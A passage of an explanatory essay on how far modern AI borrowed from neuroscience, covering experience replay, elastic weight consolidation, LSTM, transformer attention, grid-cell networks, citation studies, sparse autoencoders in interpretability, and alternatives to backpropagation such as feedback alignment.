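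Hassabis and colleagues also write that replay works better if the network favours highly rewarding events, as the hippocampus seems to, and cite a 2015 paper by Tom Schaul and colleagues. But Schaul's method favours experiences with a large prediction error, which may involve no reward. It beat random replay on 41 of 49 games. Although Schaul's group mentioned the evidence from rodents, the method builds on prioritised sweeping, a planning technique from the early 1990s that Mnih and colleagues had already suggested as a model for better replay.

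A better example of borrowing is episodic control. In 2007 the neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued that an animal new to a place has too little experience to estimate values reliably, so it should use its hippocampus to remember what worked best before and repeat it. Charles Blundell and colleagues at DeepMind cited this theory in 2016 and built it into a program. For each action, the program stores the situations in which it took that action and the best total reward that followed. In a new situation, it averages the rewards from the most similar stored situations for each action. If the three most similar cases of jumping led to 8, 10 and 12 points and the three most similar of waiting led to 3, 4 and 5, it jumps. The program at first learned much faster than the Deep Q-Network, as the theory predicted.

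### Protecting old weights

Replay prevents forgetting by repeating old lessons, and another approach is to protect the connections that store them. When a mouse learns a task, some of the spines on its dendrites, where excitatory synapses sit, grow larger and can stay that way for months. Neuroscientists call this lasting stabilisation of synapses "synaptic consolidation". In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used light to shrink recently enlarged spines, and the mice lost the skill they had just learned.

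James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind cited these findings in the introduction to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) and described their own algorithm, elastic weight consolidation, as "analogous to synaptic consolidation". After the network has learned task A, it learns task B by minimising

L = L_B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is a weight, and θᵢᴬ is its value after task A. Fᵢ measures how important the weight is to task A, and λ sets the importance of old tasks relative to the new one. The second term pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that are more important to task A.

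Suppose two weights both equal 1 after task A, and task B would be easiest if both were 0. Let B's error be half the sum of their squares, and let λ be 1. Without the springs, both weights would go to 0 and the network would forget task A. With the springs, each weight settles at F/(1 + F). If F is 9 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second, the first settles at 0.9 and the second at 0.2. The network learns task B mostly by changing the weight that matters less for task A.

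The algorithm measures each weight's importance by its Fisher information, a quantity from statistics. To estimate it, the algorithm calculates how steeply the log probability of an answer changes with that weight, squares this slope, and averages the result over many examples. Kirkpatrick's group derived the penalty from Bayes' rule by treating what the network learned from task A as its prior belief about the weights and approximating that belief with a bell curve. The idea of making some connections harder to change came from biology, but the method for choosing which ones and by how much came from statistics, and could have led to the same formula without any knowledge of spines. Still, this is the clearest borrowing of the four examples, because the paper cites specific findings about synapses and the algorithm includes a matching operation.

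The group tested the method on handwritten digits and on sequences of ten Atari games. For the digits, they created each new task by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way. The method preserved old skills much better than ordinary training, but on Atari it scored below ten separate networks trained on one game each. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits, though the method learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

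Ferenc Huszár objected in 2018 that elastic weight consolidation counts early tasks twice when there are more than two. It adds a new penalty after each task, even though the weights learned for the second task already reflect the first. Kirkpatrick's group replied that the penalty worked in practice. A review, *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), described the method as promising but its theoretical basis and wider use as unresolved.

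Elastic weight consolidation showed a bigger weakness in a harder test. In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias trained networks on the ten digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, then tested them on all ten. Networks using elastic weight consolidation got about 20% right, no better than a network with no protection, which could identify only the last pair. A network that also trained on imitations of the earlier digits, generated by a second network, got about 91%. Replay lets a network compare digits from different pairs, such as a 3 and an 8, in the same period of training, which protecting the weights can't do.

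Developers of large language models have also relied more on replay. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues showed that a model can learn from a large new body of text about as well as if it had been retrained from scratch, if developers adjust the learning rate and mix in some old text. They found that 5% old text was enough when the new text was similar, and they used 25% when it was in another language. This mixing is close to what McClelland and colleagues recommended, though developers can keep the old text itself and need nothing like a hippocampus to store it. The method updates a model in occasional large batches. During use, a language model's weights normally stay fixed, and it stores new information in the text it is processing or in separate files.

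### Working memory

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Hassabis and colleagues see "close parallels" between early brain-inspired networks and long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that dominated speech recognition and translation in the mid-2010s. The evidence supports this similarity, but not the idea that LSTM's design came from those earlier networks.

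LSTM was developed to solve a problem with training recurrent networks by backpropagation. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so what it has processed so far can affect what it does next. During training, backpropagation sends the error back through every time step, multiplying it by a factor each time. If the factor is 1.1, the error grows nearly 14,000-fold over 100 steps. If it is 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the error remains, and the network can't learn that something early in a sentence mattered. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this shrinkage, now called the vanishing gradient problem, in his 1991 thesis in Munich.

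In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber solved it by making the factor exactly 1. Their network contains memory cells whose content c follows, in the later standard form,

c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

where g is the new information, i is an input gate that decides how much of it to store, and f is a forget gate, which other researchers in Schmidhuber's group added around 2000. If the cell stores 0.8 and then keeps f at 1 and i at 0, it still holds 0.8 a hundred steps later, and the error travels back along the same path without shrinking. The network learns when to open and close its gates.

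Long short-term memory (LSTM) takes its name from psychology, but the argument for it was about how errors flow through a network. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain also uses gates, and that deep structures called the basal ganglia control when the information held in the prefrontal cortex is updated. Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank, who built a detailed model of this in 2006, noted its similarity to LSTM.

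Alex Graves and two colleagues at DeepMind described the neural Turing machine in a 2014 paper that includes a section on the psychology and neuroscience of working memory. In the classic psychological theory, a "central executive" directs attention and uses separate stores for sounds and images. Graves's system is similarly divided into a neural network, called the controller, and a table of numbers that the controller reads and writes. The controller can find a row by comparing a pattern with the contents of every row, or it can move to a neighbouring row.

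In one test, the network had to copy a list of random patterns. After training on lists of up to 20 patterns, it could copy much longer ones, while an LSTM network failed on lists slightly longer than 20. Its 2016 successor, the differentiable neural computer, learned to find the shortest route on an underground map.

The paper explicitly draws on psychology, but it also compares the design with a Turing machine and with von Neumann's computer, which separates the processor from the memory. An engineer could have taken the same division from any computer. The theory of the central executive came from experiments on how people perform two tasks at once, so the influence on AI here came from cognitive psychology, with little contribution from the study of neurons.

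### Attention

A person looking for a friend in a crowd examines one face after another, because the visual system can't analyse them all in detail at once. Psychologists call this selection "attention", and it gives some things more processing at the expense of others.

Hassabis and colleagues describe networks that copy the way people move their eyes. In 2014 Mnih and colleagues built one that takes a series of "glimpses" of an image, each sharp in the middle and blurred around it, and learns where to look next. Their paper begins with human eye movements, so the borrowing is documented. As one would expect from the biology, the amount of computation no longer has to grow with the size of the image.

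The attention in language models began as a solution to a problem in machine translation. In 2014 translation networks read a sentence word by word, encoded it as a single list of numbers, and produced the translation from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, so the networks translated long sentences badly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network keep a separate list for each word and calculate how relevant each list was before producing each word of the translation. This raised the network's score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation quality from 17.8 to 26.8, and quality no longer fell on long sentences.

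"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) cites work on translation and neural networks, but no research on attention in people or animals. Bahdanau called the network RNNsearch. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled that the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts, and that Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing. He was recalling events from ten years earlier, but the paper uses the word only a few times, which fits his account. If his account is right, the method came partly from his own experience of shifting attention, and not from research on the brain.

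In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a network almost entirely from this operation and called it the transformer. Each word produces three lists of numbers. The query describes what the word is looking for, the key describes what it offers to others, and the value is the information it passes on. The terms are those of databases. To update a word, the network multiplies its query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each score by the square root of the length of the key, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

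weight = e^score / (sum of e^score over all the words)

The word then receives the weighted average of the values.

In the sentence "The dog chased the cat because it was hungry", the word "it" might have the query (1, 1, 0, 2) and attend to three earlier words. Each key has four numbers, so the network divides the scores by 2, the square root of 4.

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
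|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| chased | (1, 1, 0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The result is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33). The network now represents "it" mostly by information about the dog. The network computes the queries, keys and values from each word with weights it learns by backpropagation.

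Vaswani's group gave engineering reasons for the design. A recurrent network has to process words one after another, while a transformer can process a whole training text at once, which suits modern chips. Information also passes between distant words in a single step, so the network learns connections between them more easily. The group divided the scores by the square root because long keys would otherwise give large scores, which would push one weight close to 1 and the rest close to 0 and make the slopes too small for learning. The paper cites no neuroscience or psychology of attention.

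The operation also does nearly the opposite of what attention does for an animal. Animals select because they can't process everything. A transformer in its basic form first compares every word with every other, which means a million comparisons each time for a text of 1,000 words, and only then gives some words little weight. Hassabis and colleagues discuss glimpses and translation together, as attention directed outwards and inwards, which makes the attention used in translation look more biological than its history supports.

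### Likenesses found afterwards

The stronger connections between transformers and the brain came later. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues in Hochreiter's group showed that attention is mathematically the same as one step of recall in a modern kind of Hopfield network. If the keys and values are both stored memories, a query is an incomplete memory and the weighted average is the network's estimate of the complete one. In the example above, tripling the divided scores would raise the weight on "dog" from 0.67 to 0.95, so the network would recall almost a single memory instead of a blend.

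In 2022, James Whittington and colleagues showed that a transformer with a suitable way of representing position closely matches an existing model of the hippocampus. In 2025, Gershman and two colleagues proposed that the brain itself separates keys from values, with the hippocampus holding the keys that locate a memory and the neocortex holding its content.

These results may help explain why transformers work, but they all came after transformers were designed. The idea about keys and values is moving from AI to neuroscience, as temporal-difference learning did in the 1990s.

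### The dispute over grid cells

Some networks have also seemed to develop brain-like features that nobody put into them. A rat's entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, contains grid cells. Each one fires when the rat is at any of many places that form a triangular grid across the floor. Edvard and May-Britt Moser, whose group discovered these cells in 2005, shared a Nobel Prize for this work. Many neuroscientists think the cells help an animal keep track of its position from its own movements.

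In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London trained a recurrent network built with an LSTM on the speed and turns of a simulated rat. The network learned to predict the activity of place cells, each of which fires in a particular place, and of cells that signal the direction of the head. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer developed grid-like patterns of activity. When the researchers added this network to a reinforcement learning agent, the agent navigated mazes better than comparison agents and took shortcuts when doors opened. Silencing the most grid-like units impaired its navigation more than silencing other units did.

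The training targets were imitations of brain cells, so evolution and gradient descent did not reach the same solution independently, although it looked like convergence. The patterns also depended on dropout, the random silencing of units during training.

In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks of this general kind to test how much such choices matter. Nearly 90% learned to keep track of position, but only about 10% of those developed anything like grid cells, even by a generous standard. Grids appeared mainly when the simulated place cells had firing fields of a certain width, surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and they argued that real place cells have no such ring. In their view, researchers who already knew about grid cells had adjusted the settings until the cells appeared.

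Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had produced grid cells in similar networks, replied that the critics had mostly tested cases where grids should not be expected. Their 2019 theory had specified which kinds of target would produce grids, and those targets produced them reliably. Schaeffer's group answered in 2023 that this supported their criticism, since the grids then come from the chosen targets and not from the task of keeping track of position.

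Sorscher's theory is an achievement because it predicts when grid patterns will appear. But thousands of networks solved the position-tracking task without grids, which is strong evidence against the original claim that grids arise because navigation needs them. Banino's agent may still have benefited from its grid-like units, since it performed worse without them. However, the experiment doesn't show that an engineer who had never heard of grid cells would have ended up with them.

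## How much does today's AI owe to neuroscience?

Today's AI owes neuroscience its basic picture of simple units joined by adjustable connections, along with a few later ideas such as the layout of convolutional networks. The advances of the past ten years owe it much less. Citation studies support this view, but they are bad at detecting older influences. At least one of these influences is still leading to new research. The method many researchers use to look inside language models began as a theory of the visual cortex.

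### What the citation studies found

Citation studies treat a citation from one field to another as a sign of influence. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, reported that the connection between the two fields is real and strengthening, but narrow. Much of what AI takes from neuroscience consists of classical concepts, while neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI. Duarte wrote that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

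The concepts are old. Hebb's postulate dates from 1949 and Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy from 1962. A typical laboratory tool is DeepLabCut, released in 2018, which tracks an animal's body parts in video after a scientist has marked them in a couple of hundred frames. It uses a convolutional network, so neuroscientists are now using software based on an idea that engineers took from the visual cortex.

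The Transmitter also published two commentaries on Duarte's analysis, one of which argues that the rising number of neuro-inspired AI papers is a substantial footprint. That number can rise even as neuroscience's role in AI shrinks. If neuroscience inspired 100 of 1,000 AI papers in one year and 1,000 of 50,000 some years later, the number would have risen tenfold while the share fell from 10% to 2%. Neither the number nor the share settles how much AI owes to neuroscience, because a single paper such as Fukushima's can matter more than hundreds of others.

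The same commentary points out that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. That is weaker evidence of influence, because people can notice a parallel long after engineers made the choice for other reasons, as happened with transformers.

There is more detailed evidence that tools pass from AI back to neuroscience. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, examined 855,691 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020. About 3% of them had an AI term in the title or abstract. Fontaine used a language model to place each paper on a two-dimensional map based on its title and abstract, so that papers with similar vocabulary lay close together. AI papers appeared across the map, but 36% were in one region, on brain networks and disorders such as epilepsy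 and schizophrenia. Another 22.5% were in a small, isolated region on the mathematics of neural networks.

To see how far each paper's influence spread, Fontaine measured its distance on the map from the papers that cited it:

spread = √(average of d²) / d_max

Here d is the distance to a citing paper and d_max is the distance to the farthest paper on the map. If the farthest paper is 10 away, a paper with citations from distances 3 and 4 has a spread of about 0.35. Since the 1990s, AI papers have generally had a smaller spread than other neuroscience papers. AI terms also moved from the centre towards the edge of each region's network of concepts. Fontaine concluded that neuroscientists can apply AI almost anywhere, but that it has given most of their subfields few new concepts.

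This agrees with Duarte's finding about tools, but the map is rough because flattening it preserved only about 11% of each paper's 100 nearest neighbours. The corpus leaves out conference proceedings, where AI researchers publish much of their work, and it ends before chatbots arrived. It also includes the journal *Neurocomputing*, which one major database classes only as computer science, so some of the papers counted as "AI in neuroscience" may be only about AI.

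*Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same literature, found that AI's share of neuroscience papers had reached about 10% by 2019, but that the researchers who wrote those papers had become more and more isolated in the field's network of co-authors. The number of papers has kept growing. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counted 3,993 articles on AI and neuroscience from India (growth of 254% over the period), 2,868 from the United States (57%) and 2,839 from China (144%).

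### What citation counts leave out

Scientists stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Nobody who writes about transformers cites McCulloch and Pitts for the idea of a unit that adds up its inputs, so citation counts understate what AI owes to early neuroscience. But they also understate what it owes to other fields. Backpropagation depends on the chain rule, for example, and nobody cites Leibniz for it.

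Citation counts can also be too high, because authors sometimes cite work that had no effect on what they did. DeepMind's 2015 paper on its Atari network described experience replay with neuroscience citations that the 2013 paper lacked, but the technique itself hadn't changed. A program that counts citations would wrongly record this as a new transfer from neuroscience to AI.

The other commentary on Duarte's analysis proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. Hinton and Hassabis would be examples. But a person's training shows only that they could have brought an idea from one field to the other. The same method would attribute Hopfield's network to physics, which is only partly right.

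David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, has worked in both neuroscience and AI. He has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, and also has a post at Stanford. In 2013 he, Valerio Mante and two colleagues trained a recurrent network on a task that monkeys had learned, judging either the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots. The trained network was more than a tool, because it gave them a hypothesis about how the prefrontal cortex could ignore the irrelevant feature without filtering it out beforehand. Neural recordings from the monkeys fitted this hypothesis.

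In an interview for The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), Sussillo described how neuroscience and AI grew apart from common roots. In his account, AI is more likely to help neuroscience in the short term than the reverse, though AI may still benefit from things not yet known about the brain. A podcast episode with him, *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, discusses Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with enough computing power and data keep beating cleverer designs. If so, the fields diverged mainly because engineers had less and less need for hints from the brain. The episode also considers whether studying the brain may be the only way past AI's present limits, a prediction that can't be tested by counting citations.

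Part of the separation happened long before deep learning. *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012) reports that between 1986 and 1988 the citation patterns of three AI journals converged and AI became a specialty of its own. The journal *Cognitive Science* started out between computer science, psychology and linguistics but ended up within psychology. Psychologists were making backpropagation famous in those same years, so some researchers were still working together as the institutions separated.

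### From the visual cortex to language models

Hubel and Wiesel had described simple cells, which respond to lines at a particular angle, but had not explained why a brain should have them. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, at Cornell University, proposed that the cells let the brain represent natural scenes in a sparse code, in which only a few cells need to be active for any one image.

They modelled a patch of an image, I, as a sum of features φ, each multiplied by an activity a that stands for the response of one cell. The model minimises

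E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term sums the squared errors over all pixels, so it is small if the features reproduce the image accurately. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets its weight. One penalty they tried was the absolute value, S(a) = |a|.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values 4 and 3, and the model has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). It can reproduce the image exactly with activities of 4, 3 and 0, or with 0, 0 and 5. The absolute values add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favors using only the feature that matches the whole image. If S were a² instead, the exact description with the lowest penalty would have activities of 2, 1.5 and 2.5, with all three features active.

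The penalty also lowers the activity, a side effect researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 1, E is lowest at an activity of 4.5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error that results.

The model learns in two alternating steps. It first finds the best activities for a patch with the features fixed. It then changes each feature by

Δφᵢ = ηaᵢ(I − Σ aⱼφⱼ)

which is the feature's activity times whatever part of the image remains unexplained. This resembles Hebb's rule, with the remaining error in place of the input. Olshausen and Field also had to control the size of the features, since otherwise the model could avoid the penalty by making the features larger and the activities smaller.

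They trained 192 features on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. Most became short lines and edges at particular angles and positions, much like the receptive fields of simple cells, although the formula has no term for edges. But in 2002 Dario Ringach compared the model with recordings from monkeys and found that many real cells had broad, blob-like receptive fields that the model did not produce.

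Engineers also worked on this problem, which they called dictionary learning, with the features forming a "dictionary" for describing signals. In 2006 Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published a widely used method called K-SVD, citing Olshausen and Field, and tested it on compressing images and filling in missing pixels. By then the mathematics also had other sources. In 1996, the same year as the cortex model, the statistician Robert Tibshirani had introduced the absolute-value penalty for fitting equations to data, without referring to neurons.

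Dictionary learning suits language models because their units are hard to interpret. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because distributed representation lets the network represent more concepts than it has units. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen himself and Yann LeCun used dictionary learning to look for such patterns in transformers. Two years later, Anthropic and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham did so with sparse autoencoders. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder computes

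f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

and minimises

L = Σ (x − x̂)² + λ Σ fⱼ

Here x is a list of activities inside the language model, x̂ is its reconstruction, and f holds the activities of the features. ReLU is the same rectifier that AlexNet used. The columns of V are the features. The two terms of L serve the same purposes as the two terms of E. The main change is that Olshausen and Field's model searched for the best activities for each image, while a sparse autoencoder computes activities in a single step. This takes so little computation that the autoencoder can be trained on enormous amounts of data, but its activities may not be the best ones.

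*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, applied the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and pictures. When researchers strongly activated this feature, the model said it was the bridge.

The paper notes in a footnote that sparse dictionary learning was first used to model biological neurons. In 1996 the features were a theory of what individual neurons do, whereas researchers look for features in a language model because its individual units are so hard to interpret. The debt is well documented, since the objective can be traced through a line of papers and Olshausen worked at both ends of it. But AI borrowed a theory of the cortex's goal, at Marr's computational level, and very little about how cells achieve it.

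### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls sparse dictionary learning a dominant way of breaking a language model's activity into interpretable features. But the paper argues that the model's ordinary units can also give a sparse description of how it computes, which weakens the case that a dictionary is needed.

Doubts about the method concern whether it finds real features, whether people can interpret them, and whether they are useful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, treats these as separate problems. Evidence on the first comes from 2025, when Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. In one case, only about 30% of the features were the same. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*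 (2026) argues that consistent features are close to a bare minimum, since people use the method for oversight. Classical dictionary learning often meets this standard, so the newer method may have gained speed by losing consistency.

Researchers also disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activity detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. The company still released a large new public collection of them, Gemma Scope 2, later that year. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions the tests researchers use to compare different sparse autoencoders.

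Sparse autoencoders remain a good way to generate hypotheses about what a model represents, but a feature can be interpretable without the model using it. Olshausen and Field could compare their features with recordings from simple cells, whereas nobody has an independent list of the concepts inside a language model.

### What a brain story is worth

Researchers have used or dropped brain-related names for their methods depending on whether the names helped them. Widrow's group took "neuron" out of the full name of its adaline when neural networks lost favour. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference that still had "neural" in its name, noted that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. A few years later, researchers began calling much the same methods "deep learning".

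In 1993, Geoffrey Bowker used the term "legitimacy exchange" to describe how two fields can lend each other credibility. He was writing about cybernetics, the postwar movement that compared animals with machines. In such an exchange, a researcher supports a bold claim by pointing to another field, whose members support their own claims by pointing back. Olazaran found that rival accounts of the perceptron also served the interests of those who told them.

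AI researchers can similarly cite recordings of dopamine neurons as a sign that temporal-difference learning is a fundamental method, while neuroscientists can cite the method's success in AI as a reason to believe that these neurons use it. Each argument has some merit, but anyone who accepts both has to be careful not to count the same evidence twice.

Linking a company's technical product to the brain can make it sound like a step towards understanding intelligence. In the podcast episode *BI 193 Kim Stachenfeld*, the host of Brain Inspired introduced Google DeepMind as "the AI company that sprang from neuroscience principles". That description fits Hassabis's background and some of the company's early research. It fits AlphaGo, the program that made DeepMind famous in 2016, less well, because AlphaGo relied heavily on a method of searching through possible moves that did not come from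 the brain.

Such stories also take credit from engineers. *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026), a researcher's blog post, argues that even a simple model takes long hours of debugging and adjustment, which makes it very hard to tell whether a brain-inspired design worked because of the inspiration or because of some engineering detail. The post adds that people hear mostly about the brain-inspired ideas that succeeded, because failures rarely lead to papers or products. A list of successes therefore can't show that the brain is a better source of ideas than any other, since nobody knows how many attempts were made.

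Funders have a reason to like the story that AI learns from the brain, since it lets them promise progress in two fields with one grant. In 2016 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched MICrONS, a programme of about $100 million to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the cortex. Its best-known result, published in 2025, is a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with more than 500 million synapses. Researchers used convolutional networks to trace the cells. The map is a major achievement in neuroscience, but so far the programme has shown more about how AI can help brain research than about how studying the cortex can improve AI.

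## Does the brain learn by backpropagation?

The brain almost certainly doesn't run backpropagation the way computers do, because several steps of the algorithm need signals that neurons don't seem able to send. But it may do something similar. Simulated networks can learn without the least biologically plausible steps, and experiments on mice suggest that some neurons in the cortex receive feedback specific to their own role in a task, as units do in backpropagation.

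### What backpropagation demands of neurons

In a network with one output, backpropagation sends hidden unit j the signal

δwⱼf′(aⱼ)

Here δ is the output error, wⱼ is the unit's weight to the output, and f′(aⱼ) is the slope of its activation function. Each weight into the unit changes in proportion to this signal times the weight's input. Crick complained in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most such networks were unrealistic in important respects. Neuroscientists have since objected to nearly every part of the calculation.

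The most serious objection concerns wⱼ, which stands for a synapse at the far end of the neuron's axon. Spikes normally travel along an axon in one direction only, and Crick pointed out that backpropagation seemed to need fast messages in the other direction. Slower ones exist. In 1997 Newswise reported that researchers in San Diego had weakened a hippocampal neuron's output synapse and seen the effect spread back to its input synapse, which they deliberately called "back propagation". But such messages are orders of magnitude too slow, as Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues noted in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016). A second set of neurons could carry the error instead, but its synapses would have to match the forward ones exactly and keep matching them as they changed. Grossberg named this the weight transport problem.

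Backpropagation also works in two phases. The forward pass has to finish before the backward pass begins, and the backward pass does not change the units' activity. In the cortex, however, signals constantly travel in both directions, and feedback changes neurons' activity. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence that clearly supported separate phases in the brain.

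Errors can be positive or negative, but a firing rate can't fall below zero. Neurons could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, as dopamine neurons do, but a neuron that is nearly silent can't reduce its firing much. Backpropagation also uses the slope f′, and all-or-none spikes don't have a useful one.

Weight changes also depend on earlier activity, which the network has to store because the input that caused an error may be gone by the time the error signal arrives. For a sequence, it has to store every step. Synapses may partly solve this with eligibility traces, the temporary marks that Klopf proposed. A method called e-prop combines such traces with an error signal broadcast from the output. It has trained spiking networks to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, though not quite as well as backpropagation.

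Finally, computing the output error requires a correct answer, and animals rarely have a teacher who supplies one. This objection is the easiest to answer, because an animal can predict what it will see or hear next and compare the prediction with what happens. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next word of a text.

### Learning with random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the feedback weights don't have to match the forward weights at all. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces each wⱼ in the signal with a fixed random number bⱼ. In a network with many outputs, it replaces the transposed weight matrix Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix B.

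For example, suppose a network has one input that is always 1, two hidden units without an activation function, and one output that should be 1. The weights into the hidden units start at 0, and the weights out of them start at 0.4 and 0.2. The random feedback weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2.

The output starts at 0, which is 1 too low. Backpropagation would raise the activity of both hidden units. Feedback alignment changes their incoming weights by 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.2 × (−0.5) × 1 = −0.1. The second change is a mistake because the second unit has a positive weight to the output, so its new activity of −0.1 lowers the output.

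Changes to the output weights then correct the mistake. At the next presentation, the output is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.02, which is 0.98 too low. Each output weight changes by the learning rate times this error times the activity of its hidden unit, or about 0.02 for the first and −0.02 for the second. The second weight so moves towards the negative value that would make its feedback correct. It becomes negative at the sixth update, and the two weights settle near 0.94 and −0.34. The angle between the output weights and the feedback weights, drawn as arrows, falls from 72° to 25°.

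The same thing happens in larger networks. The random feedback changes the weights into the hidden units, which changes the hidden activity, which in turn affects how the output weights are updated. The forward weights thus come to resemble B, although B never changes. Feedback is useful as long as it points within 90° of the direction backpropagation would give, and a smaller angle makes learning faster.

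Networks trained with feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of test images of handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed half of the forward and half of the feedback connections at random, the error with feedback alignment was still only 2.4%. In another version, whose units switched on and off at random, the forward and feedback signals ran at the same time, and the error was 1.8%.

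### The ImageNet test

Bartunov and colleagues, who included Lillicrap and Hinton, tested alternatives to backpropagation on ImageNet photographs, which are harder to classify than handwritten digits. To stay closer to biology, they used networks without weight sharing. The network trained with backpropagation got its first guess wrong on 71.4% of the test images, and the one trained with feedback alignment on 93.1%. They also tested target propagation. Instead of an error, this method sends back the activity each layer should have had, using connections that learn to run the network in reverse. Networks trained with versions of it were wrong on 98% to 99% of images, hardly better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. They called their results "largely negative" but thought it too early to rule the methods out.

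Random feedback seems to fail in deep networks because the forward weights don't align well enough with the feedback weights. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (2019) reports that the weight changes random feedback produces stay more than 80° from the correct direction in most layers of two standard convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

Letting the feedback weights learn as well nearly closes the gap. In the Kolen-Pollack method, each forward weight and its feedback partner receive the same change, and both decay slightly at every step. The shared changes cancel out of the difference between them, so only the decay affects it. With a decay of 1% per step, an initial difference of 1 shrinks to 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000. In the weight mirror method, units sometimes fire at random, and the feedback weights learn from how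 the next layer responds. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) compared these methods on ImageNet, with ordinary weight sharing:

| Feedback weights | Error, ResNet-18 | Error, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies (backpropagation) | 30.1% | 22.9% |
| Weight mirror | 30.2% | 23.4% |
| Kolen-Pollack | 29.2% | 23.9% |
| Correct signs only | 39.2% | 33.8% |
| Fixed and random | 97.4% | 98.9% |

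The weight transport problem is therefore much less serious than it looked in 1989. But *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) found that the Kolen-Pollack algorithm performed worse than backpropagation in deeper networks. It also argued that sending identical changes to two separate synapses is as biologically suspect as copying the weights.

Some engineers want to avoid the backward pass because it makes each layer wait for the layers after it. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer through random weights, so all the layers can learn at once. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced the random weights with a small network at each layer. Each small network learns to predict the right answer, and its slopes carry the error back. When every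 layer of a 32-layer network learned separately, this change raised accuracy on a set of small photographs in 100 categories from 15% to 50%, compared with 68% for backpropagation. The small networks need their own gradient calculation, which makes the method less plausible as biology.

### Letting the network settle

Predictive coding removes the separate error pass by letting feedback change the activity itself. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network adjusts its activity to minimise

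E = ½ Σ (hₖ − prediction of hₖ)²

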